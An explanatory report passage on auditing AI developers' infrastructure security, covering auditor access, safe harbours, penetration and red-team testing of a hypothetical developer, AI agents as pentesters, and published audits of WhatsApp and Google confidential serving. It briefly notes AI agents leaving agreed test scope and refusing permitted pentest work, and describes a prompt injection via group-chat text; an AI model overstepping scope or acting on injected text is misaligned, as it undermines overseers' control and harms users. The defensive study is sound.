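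Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. If her account is right, an infrastructure assessor would have wanted to know why she still had it.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the information it wants to protect, and the researchers can't easily rebut an accusation that they say nobody has put in writing. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to third parties. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to, although he is not a neutral witness. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside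 safety organisations.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors, which would help both sides. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, except for listed categories such as model architectures. METR has proposed that developers also allow private staff interviews. Larkfield could combine these approaches by publishing a short list of forbidden subjects and letting the assessor interview anyone in private about everything else. It should promise in writing not to punish staff who follow the rule, and send disputes to someone outside the security team's chain of command.

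Larkfield should also provide an approved encrypted channel that keeps its messages, because the record could prove that an employee had shared nothing secret. Disappearing messages, which Korbak describes as a "basic security best practice", protect conversations on a stolen phone but destroy that record.

### What a legal safe harbour would protect

A safe harbour shields people from specified legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. It may be a law or a company's promise not to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. Hurel and colleagues list safe harbours among the terms developers and evaluators could put in a contract.

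Hired assessors already have some protection, because hacking laws generally depend on whether the system's owner gave permission. A safe harbour would most help assessors who make an honest mistake about the limits of that permission, and researchers who find a flaw without a contract. It could also stop developers from suppressing embarrassing findings by threatening to sue.

Suppose one of the logins in Larkfield's May test unexpectedly opens an administrator console that belongs to the cloud host. Larkfield can promise not to sue the tester for finding it, but it can't give permission to explore another company's machines. The tester should stop, record what happened and tell both companies. Larkfield's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main hacking law, but the policy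 doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and the department can change it.

A well-drafted safe harbour would also leave an assessor liable for carelessness. If the assessor left Larkfield's customer records on an unprotected laptop, the customers should still be able to claim compensation. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a "liability gap" for this reason.

Safe harbours for assessors wouldn't protect the engineer who told them about the careless approvals, and whistleblower laws may not either. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but its list of recipients doesn't include outside assessors. Until the law changes, the engineer would have to rely mainly on Larkfield's written promise.

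## Testing the infrastructure

An assessor who has Larkfield's documents, a read-only account and permission to talk to staff usually does better to start with cheaper work than to attack straight away, because an hour of reading or conversation can show where an expensive tester should look. A common order is threat model, document review, interviews, configuration and code review, sampling of controls, penetration test, red team exercise, report, and review of fixes.

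### Following one weakness through the audit

A threat model describes who might attack and which routes they could take. Larkfield's scope statement already defines the attacker as someone with one valid login, so the assessor works out which logins would get a thief closest to Heron's weights. Suppose one of these logins belongs to a contractor who maintains the monitoring software.

According to Larkfield's documents, contractors can't access the research cluster, where engineers keep a checkpoint of Heron. In an interview, an engineer mentions that when monitoring breaks at night, contractors use a service account, a login intended for a program rather than a person. The configuration review shows that this account can read every folder on the cluster. The code review shows that the approval software requires a second person to approve a copy only when a named employee makes it.

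The assessor has found a likely weakness but doesn't know how often people have used the account or whether another defence would stop a theft. Access records help with the first question. If contractors logged in 40 times and repair tickets explain only 31 of those sessions, someone has to account for the other nine. To test the defences, a tester tries to take out the dummy file by this route during the May penetration test. If the file gets out, Larkfield's claim fails. A red team exercise would also show whether anyone noticed, but Larkfield would have to order one separately because its scope statement doesn't include it.

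Testers who read all the documents before testing may adopt the company's assumptions, including the wrong ones. An assessor with enough staff can have one tester try a few ideas of their own before reading the documents.

The report should describe each weakness, the evidence for it and how to repeat the test. The assessor carries out a fix review after the developer makes repairs. Suppose Larkfield stops the service account from reading the checkpoint folder. The assessor repeats the theft attempt, which now fails, then looks for other accounts with the same permission and finds that a backup program has it too. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a summary of attacks that testers carried out on British financial firms with the firms' consent, warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. It recommends that firms check both that a fix has been installed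 and that it works in practice.

### What to ask for, and what failure looks like

The table covers the deployment stack and the suppliers connected to it. Larkfield's narrower audit would need only the rows that are relevant to stealing weights.

| Part | Evidence to ask for | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Login and API gateway | Every account with its permissions; the helpdesk's records of password resets | A former contractor's login still works; the helpdesk resets a password for anyone who gives a plausible name |
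| Request routing | A map of every route to the model, including those for staff and partners; the settings now in force | A staff tool sends requests to the model without passing the filters |
| Safety filters | A record of each change and who made it; counts of requests screened and requests answered | One engineer can switch a filter off alone; the model answered more requests than the filter screened |
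| Inference servers | Settings from every server; a list of who can log in; limits on outgoing data | An administrator can copy the decrypted weights alone; nothing limits how fast data leaves |
| Weight storage and backups | A scan for files large enough to be weights; records of who used the decryption keys | The scan finds a copy that is missing from the inventory |
| Logs and stored data | Records of which staff opened customers' conversations, and why; proof of deletion | Support staff can search any conversation without giving a reason |
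| Build system | Approvals for code changes; the permissions of AI coding agents; a comparison of the approved code with the running software | A change reached customers without a second engineer's approval |
| Suppliers | Each supplier's logins and what they open; how quickly the developer can cancel them | One stolen supplier login opens customer records |

To test availability, the assessor can ask to watch Larkfield restore a service from its backups. This could reveal, for example, that a backup nobody had tried to restore before is incomplete. If a service uses confidential computing, the assessor also checks whether the signed statement from the hardware matches the software the developer says the service runs.

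An assessor should also look for signs that an intruder has already gained access. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a compromise assessment and recommends independent reviews. A penetration test could miss a past intrusion if the developer has since fixed the flaw without knowing that someone had used it.

Even large financial firms have simple security failures like those in the table. Across 13 CBEST tests in 2025, the Bank of England counted 469 successful uses of attackers' tactics, about 36 per test. Testers exploited passwords left in spreadsheets and open folders, service accounts with too many permissions, and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. Some firms had too little separation between their development systems and the systems customers use, and others couldn't detect data leaving. AI developers also have helpdesks and service accounts, and most have had less time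 to secure them.

### How many cases to sample

Some controls leave more records than an assessor can read. Suppose Larkfield's engineers made 12,000 software changes in six months, and a second engineer was supposed to approve each one. The assessor picks some changes at random and checks whether each one was approved.

If a fraction *p* of the changes skipped approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes includes none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5 per cent skipped approval, the chance that a sample of 59 misses them all is 0.95^59, or about 0.049, so the assessor has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With a sample of 25, the chance of missing them all is 0.95^25, or about 28 per cent.

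| True failure rate | Sample size | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 72% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 59 | 45% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59 | 0.59% |

Some changes may have skipped approval even if every change in the sample had it. If 59 sampled changes all had approval, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of all changes skipped it, but that could still be nearly 600 changes. If 299 sampled changes all had approval, there could still be nearly 120 without it. Sampling is therefore useful evidence about whether engineers generally follow the rule, but it can't rule out the single unapproved change that an intruder needs.

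The arithmetic also holds only if the assessor picks at random from the full list. Even then, a random sample will often miss a small group with a high failure rate. If 40 of the 12,000 changes were emergency repairs, which engineers are most tempted to push through alone, a sample of 59 has about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them, so the assessor should check all 40 separately.

The last row of the table shows where sampling stops being useful. If one server in 10,000 has a setting that lets anyone read the weights, a random sample of 59 servers has a 0.59 per cent chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the assessor would have to check 9,500 servers, and might as well check them all. A program can do this by reading the settings on each server and comparing them with the approved ones. Larkfield's assessor will examine every recorded copy of the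 weights for the same reason.

Complete checks can fail too. A server missing from Larkfield's inventory won't be on the program's list, so the assessor should compare the inventory with the cloud host's bill, which probably includes every machine Larkfield rents. The program might also contain a mistake, and the assessor can test for this by deliberately giving a spare server the wrong setting and seeing whether the program detects it.

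### Testing live systems safely

A copy of Larkfield's systems would be safer to attack than the real ones, but it probably wouldn't include the forgotten accounts or the tired engineer on night duty. CBEST therefore requires tests on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. Testers can still try a risky technique on a copy first.

Before testing starts, someone with the authority to approve it has to give written permission that names the systems, dates and testers. Without it, the testers may be committing a crime. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the firm to confirm that the contracts are in place before a project moves past the hiring stage.

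The contract should also say what the testers may not do. The European Central Bank's guide to threat-led exercises, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), rules out destroying equipment, deliberately interrupting critical services, and threatening or bribing employees. At Larkfield, testers should also stay away from real weights and customers' conversations, since a dummy file and an invented customer account work just as well. To prove that a destructive attack is possible, they can stop once they are able to carry it out, for example when they have the access needed to install a change that disables a safety filter.

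Larkfield also needs a few named people who can halt the test at any hour, and the testers need a number to call if a server starts to fail. One of those people should be senior enough to hear about security alarms early, so that a defender who detects the test doesn't mistake it for a real attack and call the police. The same people should halt the test if the testers come across a real intruder. A manager could misuse this power to avoid embarrassment when the testers are close to succeeding, so the report should list every halt with its reason and length.

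Larkfield can't give permission on behalf of its cloud host. The largest hosts generally let customers test their own rented systems without asking, but they forbid attacks that flood a network and require approval for some other kinds of exercise. Larkfield should read the current rules and get written consent for anything they don't clearly allow. That could include moving a two-terabyte dummy file, which might set off the host's own alarms. If an exercise will include cloud providers, the ECB recommends telling them in confidence beforehand. Larkfield should do the same with other suppliers.

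### Running a threat-led exercise

The ECB wrote its framework for threat-led exercises mainly for large financial institutions, but organisations of any size in any sector can use it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets binding standards for financial firms that must undergo such tests. No equivalent exists for AI developers, but they could use the same method.

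CBEST exercises last nine to 12 months on average. The company spends about six weeks setting the scope and hiring intelligence researchers and testers. Only a small control group inside the company knows about the exercise. The researchers then spend around ten weeks studying who would plausibly attack the company and what those attackers could learn about it. They must consider malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers. For a frontier developer, they might write a scenario in which a criminal group buys a contractor's login and tries to steal the model's weights.

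The testing phase takes about 14 weeks, and TIBER-EU requires at least 12 weeks of active testing. The testers try to reach agreed targets, called flags. At an AI developer, one flag could be a dummy file in the weight storage, and another could be the ability to change the build system. Testers can change their methods when something blocks them, as a real attacker would.

If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a login inside the network, so they can test the next layer of defence. Both schemes require a record of this help. If the testers reached Heron's weights only because Larkfield gave them a contractor's login, the exercise shows what could happen after someone steals such a login, but not how hard it is to steal.

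After active testing ends, the control group tells the defenders about the exercise. Under TIBER-EU, the testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders have ten weeks from the end of testing to report what they detected and when. The testers and defenders then go through the attack together. Comparing their timelines might show that an alarm went off on the second day but an analyst dismissed it as false. The remedy would then be better training or fewer false alarms, rather than another alarm. The testers also remove their tools, and the company changes any passwords they obtained.

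According to the Bank of England, a company being tested can make itself look good by leaving weak systems out of scope, warning its security team, altering the final report or pressing the testers for a favourable result. Testers who suspect any of this have to tell the regulator. Frontier developers have no such regulator, so this requirement is probably the hardest part of CBEST to copy. An independent board committee like the one the White House accord promises could do some of the regulator's job, if the testers can contact it directly.

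A full exercise would also be expensive for a company of Larkfield's size. The ECB treats one exercise every three years as normal because of the cost. AI infrastructure changes much faster than that, so a developer would need smaller tests between full exercises.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents can do some of this work more cheaply. The best comparison with human testers is a university study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a live network of about 8,000 machines. They also built and tested two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent system in which one AI model supervises others. They scored the professionals and agents on the severity and difficulty of the flaws each found in up to ten hours.

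The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, reporting nine real flaws and raising two false alarms. It used a mixture of models and cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the study's figure of $60 an hour for a professional. The often-quoted figure of $18 an hour is for the other version, which used only GPT-5. That version beat half of the professionals, but five of its 11 reports were false alarms. Neither figure for ARTEMIS includes the cost of the researcher who watched each session or the people who would have to check the reports.

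Agents and people missed different things. ARTEMIS could investigate up to eight leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that people had given up on because their web browsers refused to load its page. But ARTEMIS handled graphical screens badly. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool, while ARTEMIS reported only minor problems with the tool until the researchers gave it hints. An assessor would therefore benefit from using both. Agents can try every server and repeat the work after each large change, while people can interview staff and think about how several small flaws might combine.

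The models in the study date from 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview, so today's agents are probably better at this. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic suggests agents can now quickly find a way into a well-defended company, although the supplier's software they went through may have been an easy target.

Agents can also leave the agreed scope, as Anthropic's models did during tests. In Lin and colleagues' study, a researcher watched every session and could end it by stopping the agent's program, shutting down its machine or cutting the connection. No agent left the scope. At Larkfield, the network should block an agent from reaching anything outside the scope, because an agent can misread an instruction more easily than it can get past a blocked connection.

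An AI agent sends what it finds to the company that runs its model, so an assessor who used OpenAI's models to test Anthropic would give a competitor a list of Anthropic's weaknesses. If the assessor used Anthropic's own model, Anthropic's defenders could discover the test in its logs. Running an open-weight model on the assessor's own machines avoids both problems, though the model may be less capable. The assessor may also need special permission to use a commercial model for hacking, and two of the agent systems in the university study refused the task altogether.

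### What a clean result means

If all the attempts to steal Larkfield's dummy file fail, that could mean that the weights are well protected or that the testers didn't find the way in. The university study suggests the second explanation may be common. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but no one found more than 13. Most of the flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports, and nobody knows how many all ten missed. They had less time than the one or two weeks a normal test allows, so Larkfield's testers should do better, but they could still miss a lot.

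The better the testers are at finding a route that exists, the more a clean result should reassure Larkfield. If 50 of 100 companies like Larkfield have a route that a thief could use, testers who find such a route 40 per cent of the time will find it at 20 of them. The other 30 will get a clean result along with the 50 secure companies, so 30 of the 80 clean results, or 37.5 per cent, will be wrong. If the testers find the route 90 per cent of the time, only five of 55 clean results will be wrong, or about 9 per cent.

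Nobody knows the real detection rate for a given team. Larkfield's board could estimate it roughly by having someone hide a second dummy checkpoint in an unlikely folder without telling the testers. If the testers miss it, their failure to find anything else is weaker evidence that there was nothing else to find.

If a competent team spends weeks testing Larkfield's systems and finds no critical flaws, those systems are probably harder to break into than the university network in the study, where all ten professionals found at least one.

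To judge how much a test rules out, readers need to know how many hours it took, what access the testers had, and what was excluded. Ten hours across 8,000 machines is 4.5 seconds each, so nobody in the study could have examined more than a small part of the network closely. Access matters at least as much as hours. A test that finds nothing is better evidence if the testers had the source code and a valid login than if they started with only a web address. Exclusions matter because a test that left out suppliers would not cover the route that intruders took in all three of the 2026 cases.

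It also matters whether the defenders noticed the testers. If they caught the testers within an hour, a real thief might have met the same response, but a thief could have carried on if the testers went unnoticed and only stopped because they ran out of time. This evidence counts only if the defenders didn't know about the test. Lin and colleagues couldn't measure detection because the university's IT staff knew about the study and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

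CBEST also asks testers what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. If Larkfield held such a test, the report could put all this in a few lines:

Two testers spent 240 hours over four weeks trying to take a dummy file out of Larkfield's systems. They started with four valid logins and could read the source code for weight storage. All nine attempts failed. The security team, which did not know about the test, detected six of them, the fastest within 40 minutes. The testers did not attack suppliers or try to deceive staff. With another month, they would have tried a further route through the backup system.

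A customer could reasonably find this somewhat reassuring, but should ask about the backup system and the three undetected attempts. Those attempts failed, but a real thief could have kept trying without anyone at Larkfield knowing.

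## What published audits of AI serving systems found

Larkfield's audit is invented, but security firms have published detailed reports on two real AI services. Meta hired NCC Group and Trail of Bits to review the system that summarises WhatsApp messages on request. Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. Both systems are meant to stop even the companies' own engineers from reading what users send, so the reviewers spent much of their time on attacks by insiders.

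Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues wrote NCC's report on WhatsApp, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025). Hess, Hussain and colleagues wrote Trail of Bits' report on the same system, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025). Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote NCC's report on Google, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025).

### How confidential serving works

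On an ordinary server, an administrator can read users' messages while a model is processing them, even if they arrived encrypted. Confidential serving tries to prevent this with a protected hardware environment, often called a trusted execution environment. The processor isolates part of the machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. WhatsApp's system uses AMD processors with this feature and runs its software in virtual machines, which behave like separate computers inside one server. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read their memory. With the protection on, it can still start and stop them but shouldn't be able to read or change their memory. The models run on NVIDIA chips with a similar mode.

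Remote attestation gives the user's phone evidence that all this is switched on. Each AMD chip contains a small security processor with its own signing key, derived from a secret that AMD put into the chip at the factory. When a virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the virtual machine's software. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint, and AMD's certificates confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

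A fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the software secretly copies messages. Meta therefore submits the fingerprint of each approved version to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs and publishes it. The phone won't send messages to software whose fingerprint Cloudflare hasn't signed. Meta could still get a signature for software that copies messages, but this would leave a public record that researchers could investigate.

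### What the phone checks before it sends anything

The two WhatsApp reports describe the process in detail. With the repairs that Meta made during the reviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. The app gets an anonymous token from Meta, which shows that a genuine user is within the daily limit without revealing which user. It gets the encryption key for Meta's gateway from Fastly, another internet company.
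2. The app contacts Meta through Fastly. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but can't read the traffic, while Meta's gateway passes the traffic on without seeing the address.
3. Meta's server sends back the chip's signed statement, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signature. The app checks that the certificates lead back to an AMD key built into the app.
4. The app checks that the chip's firmware (its built-in software) is recent enough, and that the version in the statement matches the one in AMD's certificate.
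5. The app checks that the statement belongs to this connection. It must contain a fingerprint of the server's public key and a random number that the phone has just chosen.
6. The app checks that Cloudflare has signed the software's fingerprint within the past 90 days, and that the software is of the right type for the job.
7. If any check fails, the app closes the connection. Otherwise it sends the messages, encrypted so that only software inside the protected environment can read them.

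The orchestrator, the server that receives the messages, makes similar checks on two other machines before sending them anything. One runs the model that writes the summary, and the other runs a model that checks the summary against Meta's standards. The phone doesn't check either machine directly.

Five of the safeguards in this list were missing when the review began: a source other than Meta for the gateway's key, the comparison of firmware versions, the random number, the 90-day limit and the check on the type of software.

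Google's phones do less checking. According to Anderson and colleagues, the app encrypts its data with a public key that Google has built in. The matching private key sits in a Google key store, which uses it only for a server authorised by Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime examines the server's attestation, so the user relies on one part of Google to check another.

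Anderson and colleagues think that Google as a company will inevitably be able to read the data, because it designs the chips that process the data. They conclude that the system protects users well against rogue employees, but not against a decision by the company to read their data. They are right about the chips, but that doesn't fully explain why the phone leaves the software check to Google, since Apple also designs its own server chips and its phones check the software themselves.

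### Letting outsiders inspect the software

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to process AI requests too large for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's software appears in a public log. Apple designed the log so that the company can add entries but can't secretly remove or change them. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it.

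In October 2024 Apple released tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download that software, run it in a virtual machine and attack it. Apple also published the source code of some security components and offered up to $1 million for the most serious kind of flaw. Researchers can do this work without a contract with Apple, and can examine later versions without waiting for the company to commission another review.

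Outsiders still can't check everything. Apple publishes most of the software only as compiled code, which is much harder to read than source code. Researchers also have to take Apple's word about how it builds the chips and guards the data centres.

Meta (2025) made a similar promise when it introduced the WhatsApp system that April, saying independent researchers would be able to verify it continuously. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta planned to let anyone who accepted its terms obtain the virtual machine images (complete copies of the software). It planned to show the model weights and the models' standing instructions only to third parties under confidentiality agreements. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders couldn't rebuild the images from public source code and so couldn't confirm that any code Meta published was the code it ran. They rated this a high-severity flaw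 and recommended that Meta publish as much source code as possible and commit to a maximum delay before releasing each image.

The two firms also disagree about Cloudflare's log. Hess and colleagues describe it as a public, append-only ledger like Apple's. Bakos Lang and colleagues thought it was only a set of signed files on Cloudflare's server, and warned that Meta's terminology was slightly misleading. With a plain set of files, Cloudflare could remove an entry or show different lists to different people, possibly without anyone noticing. Hess and colleagues did note that the system relies on one company being honest, but only as an informational finding. The firms may have looked at different stages of the work.

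Google's system was the least open of the three. Google published fingerprints of the software, but Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it had given internal access could check whether someone had compromised a component. Google told the researchers it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

### Scope, effort and results

| | NCC Group on WhatsApp | Trail of Bits on WhatsApp | NCC Group on Google |
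|---|---|---|---|
| Period | First half of 2025 | February 2025; repairs checked in April and May | April to September 2025 |
| Effort | 115 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days checking repairs | 100 person-days, 15 of them on the public report |
| Main method | Reading source code, with some tests on development systems | Reading code and settings; attacking virtual machines with altered hypervisors | Design review; reading selected code and settings |
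| Findings | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational |
| Repairs | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 not fixed | All 11 marked only "Reported" |
| Left out | Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and NVIDIA; outside code libraries | Physical attacks; those four companies' own software; full analysis of the software that runs the models | The AMD-based platform; the phone apps |

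Meta at least partly fixed every flaw that Trail of Bits rated high or medium. It only partly fixed two of the high-rated flaws, which are among these three: the images that outsiders can't rebuild, a missing check on the NVIDIA chips, and a failure to confirm that the AMD chips belong to Meta. Three of the four low-rated flaws stayed open, including one that could let sensitive data into logs on the user's phone. The reports give Meta's reasons for the flaws it didn't fix. For example, Meta told NCC that it could accept keeping a secret key unencrypted inside the protected environment because the key is short-lived and exists only in memory.

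All three medium-rated findings from NCC's WhatsApp review are marked as fixed. The one unfixed finding concerned the same failure to tie the system to Meta's own chips, and Meta was still working on a fix when NCC rechecked in April 2025.

Google's results are harder to judge because NCC didn't report retesting any of the 11 findings. Two of the three medium-rated findings would let an attacker overload a program by sending it too much data. The third could reveal who sent a request. A phone has to identify itself to one Google server before it sends an anonymous request to another, so if only one person is using the service then, the timing reveals who they are. Google replied that the requests are difficult to tell apart when many people use the service at once. It said it was working on the two overload flaws.

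Anderson and colleagues also had to rely on Google for some of their evidence. They wanted to know whether a crashing program would save a copy of its memory, which might contain users' data. They lacked permission to check this themselves, so Google's staff crashed the programs over a shared screen and showed that no copy appeared. The reviewers couldn't confirm Google's claim that only three programs handle raw user data. They had time for only a light review of each of the more than 370 other services these programs can contact. The crash demonstration offers roughly the assurance of AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, although other parts of the review involved reading a program's full source code.

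The number of findings can't show whether Google's system was more secure than Meta's. NCC spent 36 of its 100 days at Google on an architecture review and the public report, and left out parts that might have produced more findings, such as the phone apps. A team that reports every small improvement it can think of will also produce a longer list.

News coverage of the WhatsApp reviews needs some care too. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Trail of Bits' results became public on April 7, 2026, and that Meta had addressed every issue before launch. The second claim is true only if deciding to leave a flaw alone counts as addressing it. The date is probably wrong as well. Hess and colleagues dated their final report August 26, 2025, and the firm's catalogue entry, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), gives the same month. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on WhatsApp came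 out on August 27. The journalists behind heise online's *Writing Help*, an article that was online by February 2026, describe both reports as already published. The likeliest date is therefore late August 2025, and CyberInsider may have taken its date from a later blog post in which Trail of Bits discussed the audit. (The Google report followed on November 11, 2025, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on that review.)

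### Three flaws that Meta repaired

Trail of Bits' blog post *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains how several of the flaws worked.

The chip's signed attestation statement originally lacked a freshness check, so nothing tied it to a particular moment or connection. An attacker who broke into one protected environment once and copied its statement and secret keys could have set up a fake server anywhere and shown every phone the copied statement. The phones would have accepted it and sent their users' messages. A single break-in that might otherwise have exposed one session would have worked indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding to the statement the random number that the phone chooses for each connection. Phones now reject old statements because they contain the wrong number.

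heise online treats this as the same flaw as one that NCC found, but they are different. NCC's concerned Cloudflare's signatures, which never expired. If researchers found a hole in an old version of the software, an attacker inside Meta could have gone on running that version, and phones would still have accepted it as approved. Phones now reject signatures more than 90 days old.

As this repair shows, a problem can be called "fixed" while some of the risk remains. Bakos Lang and colleagues had advised that obsolete software should become unusable quickly, and noted that limits of about a week are common for similar certificates. They accepted a 90-day limit as a fix, but an attacker could use a faulty version for almost three months unless Meta revokes it sooner.

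The chip took its fingerprint when the virtual machine started, but the machine then read a settings file that the fingerprint didn't cover. A malicious engineer could add a setting that made the system load an extra program, such as one that copied every message to another server, and the phone would still receive a valid fingerprint. Meta couldn't include the settings in the fingerprint because they describe parts of its network that change often. Instead, the virtual machine now accepts only a fixed list of settings, limits the length and characters of each value, and rejects settings known to be dangerous.

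AMD issues firmware updates when someone finds a way to break its chips' protection, and WhatsApp refused to connect to chips with outdated firmware. However, it took the version number from the chip's own statement, so an attacker who had already compromised old firmware could make it report a newer version. The app now compares that number with the one in AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key. The chip derives a different key for each firmware version, and compromised firmware can't forge the certificate.

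The failure to confirm that the chips belonged to Meta was harder to repair. The app would trust any genuine AMD chip, so an attacker could buy one, extract its signing key at leisure and use the key to pass off a fake server as genuine. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that academics had already extracted such a key cheaply by disturbing a chip's power supply. Guards at Meta's data centres could not prevent this, because the attacker would be working on their own chip. The attacker would still have to break into Meta's gateway to receive any messages.

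Meta has since begun publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. Hess and colleagues also wanted custody records and tamper-evident seals for each processor. Physical attacks remain a weakness of this approach. Trail of Bits didn't test any, but it notes that other researchers have since published new ones against AMD's and Intel's systems. Meta acknowledges in its technical paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, that the guarantees depend on which attacks the hardware makers and the system's designers set out to resist.

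### How differently two firms rated the same flaws

Seven of Trail of Bits' 28 findings clearly match one of NCC's 21, judging by their titles and, where available, their descriptions.

| Flaw | Trail of Bits' rating | NCC's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Meta could use the gateway's key to identify users | Medium | Medium |
| The app trusted the firmware's own version number | High | Low |
| Any AMD chip could pose as one of Meta's | High | Low |
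| The fingerprint didn't cover some settings | High | Low |
| The app didn't check the type of software | High | Low |
| The length of encrypted messages could reveal something about them | Low | Informational |
| Cloudflare's signatures never expired | Informational | Medium |

The firms agreed on only one rating, partly because NCC's overall rating takes into account how hard a flaw is to exploit. NCC rated the firmware flaw's impact as high but thought an attack unlikely to succeed, so the overall rating was low. Trail of Bits seems to have given more weight to what a successful attacker would gain.

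The settings flaw suggests another reason. Both teams found the same gap, but only Trail of Bits reported the most damaging way to use it. NCC saw that someone could change network addresses and port numbers in the settings file without detection, and rated the impact low. Trail of Bits worked out how to use the same file to run malicious code.

One report lists eight high-severity flaws and the other lists none, so a customer who compared the headline results might think that the firms had examined different systems. Comparing two developers by their number of high-severity findings would therefore be a mistake unless the same assessor had rated both.

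### Estimating how many flaws both firms missed

When two teams have searched a system separately, a method called capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of how many flaws it has. Biologists use the method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If a third of the next catch has marks, they estimate that the marked fish are a third of the total.

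Trail of Bits "marked" 28 flaws. NCC then caught 21, of which seven had marks. If NCC's catch was typical, Trail of Bits had found about a third of all the flaws:

total ≈ (28 × 21) / 7 = 84

The two firms reported 42 different flaws between them (28 + 21 − 7), so by this estimate they missed another 42.

The number of matches depends heavily on how loosely a match is defined. Four more pairs of findings overlap in part. For example, Trail of Bits found that the hypervisor could give a virtual machine unnecessary input and output ports, while NCC found that it could add unnecessary network connections. These faults are different but have much the same cause. Including still looser resemblances might bring the total to 14.

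| Shared findings | Estimated total | Different flaws reported | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (clear matches) | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| 11 (with partial matches) | 53 | 38 | 15 |
| 14 (hypothetical) | 42 | 35 | 7 |

Even if all seven matches are right and the method suits the problem perfectly, a standard formula for random error gives a range of about 43 to 114.

The method fits the problem imperfectly because it assumes that both teams searched the same system and that every flaw was equally easy to find. The firms had different scopes. NCC, for instance, looked for ways to manipulate the model through its instructions, and found that a member of a group chat could plant text that made the summary include a malicious link. Only one firm could have found a flaw that lay outside the other's scope, so the number of matches is too low and the estimate is too high.

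Audits done at different times can also produce different findings. Trail of Bits worked in February, while NCC's review continued into the spring, and Meta was changing the software throughout. One flaw that only Trail of Bits listed would have let a malicious hypervisor read protected memory by describing fake devices to the virtual machine. Meta fixed it with a custom bootloader, the program that starts the machine. NCC's scope included a "patched" bootloader, which may well have been this fix. If so, NCC had little chance of finding the original flaw.

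Other problems push the estimate down. Both firms will tend to report the flaws that are easy to find, so the matches are less impressive than they look. Meta may also have pointed both teams to the same weak spots. Both teams read its documents and talked to its engineers, and Meta was already working on some of the flaws that both reported, such as the missing expiry dates.

The firms also counted flaws differently. NCC grouped dozens of missing operating system protections into one finding. It urged Meta in its general advice to let outsiders rebuild the software from source, but didn't list their inability to do so as a numbered finding. Trail of Bits counted the same problem as a high-severity flaw.

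The figure of 84 is therefore only a rough guide, and the overlap is more informative. NCC reported only a quarter of what Trail of Bits found, and Trail of Bits reported a third of what NCC found. Counting partial matches raises these shares to 39 and 52 per cent. Both teams were experienced and had source code and weeks to work, so the university study's ten-hour limit doesn't fully explain why most flaws there appeared in only one or two testers' reports. Meta got at least ten extra findings by hiring NCC as well as Trail of Bits. A developer that can afford only one review should assume that a second would have found more.

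### Users' messages and model weights

The three reviews concern only customer data, one of the four assets that an infrastructure audit can cover, and only for particular products. They are not evidence of how well Meta or Google protects its most capable models.

WhatsApp's system had few secret model weights to steal, because the model that writes the summaries is Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose weights Meta has published. The model that checks the summaries is private, but the reviewers mainly examined whether someone could read users' messages and didn't set out to test whether someone could copy that model. The scopes of all three reviews left out training clusters, old checkpoints and research staff's laptops, which are among the first places an assessor of weight security would look. NCC also didn't consider in depth whether an insider could insert malicious code into Meta's build system.

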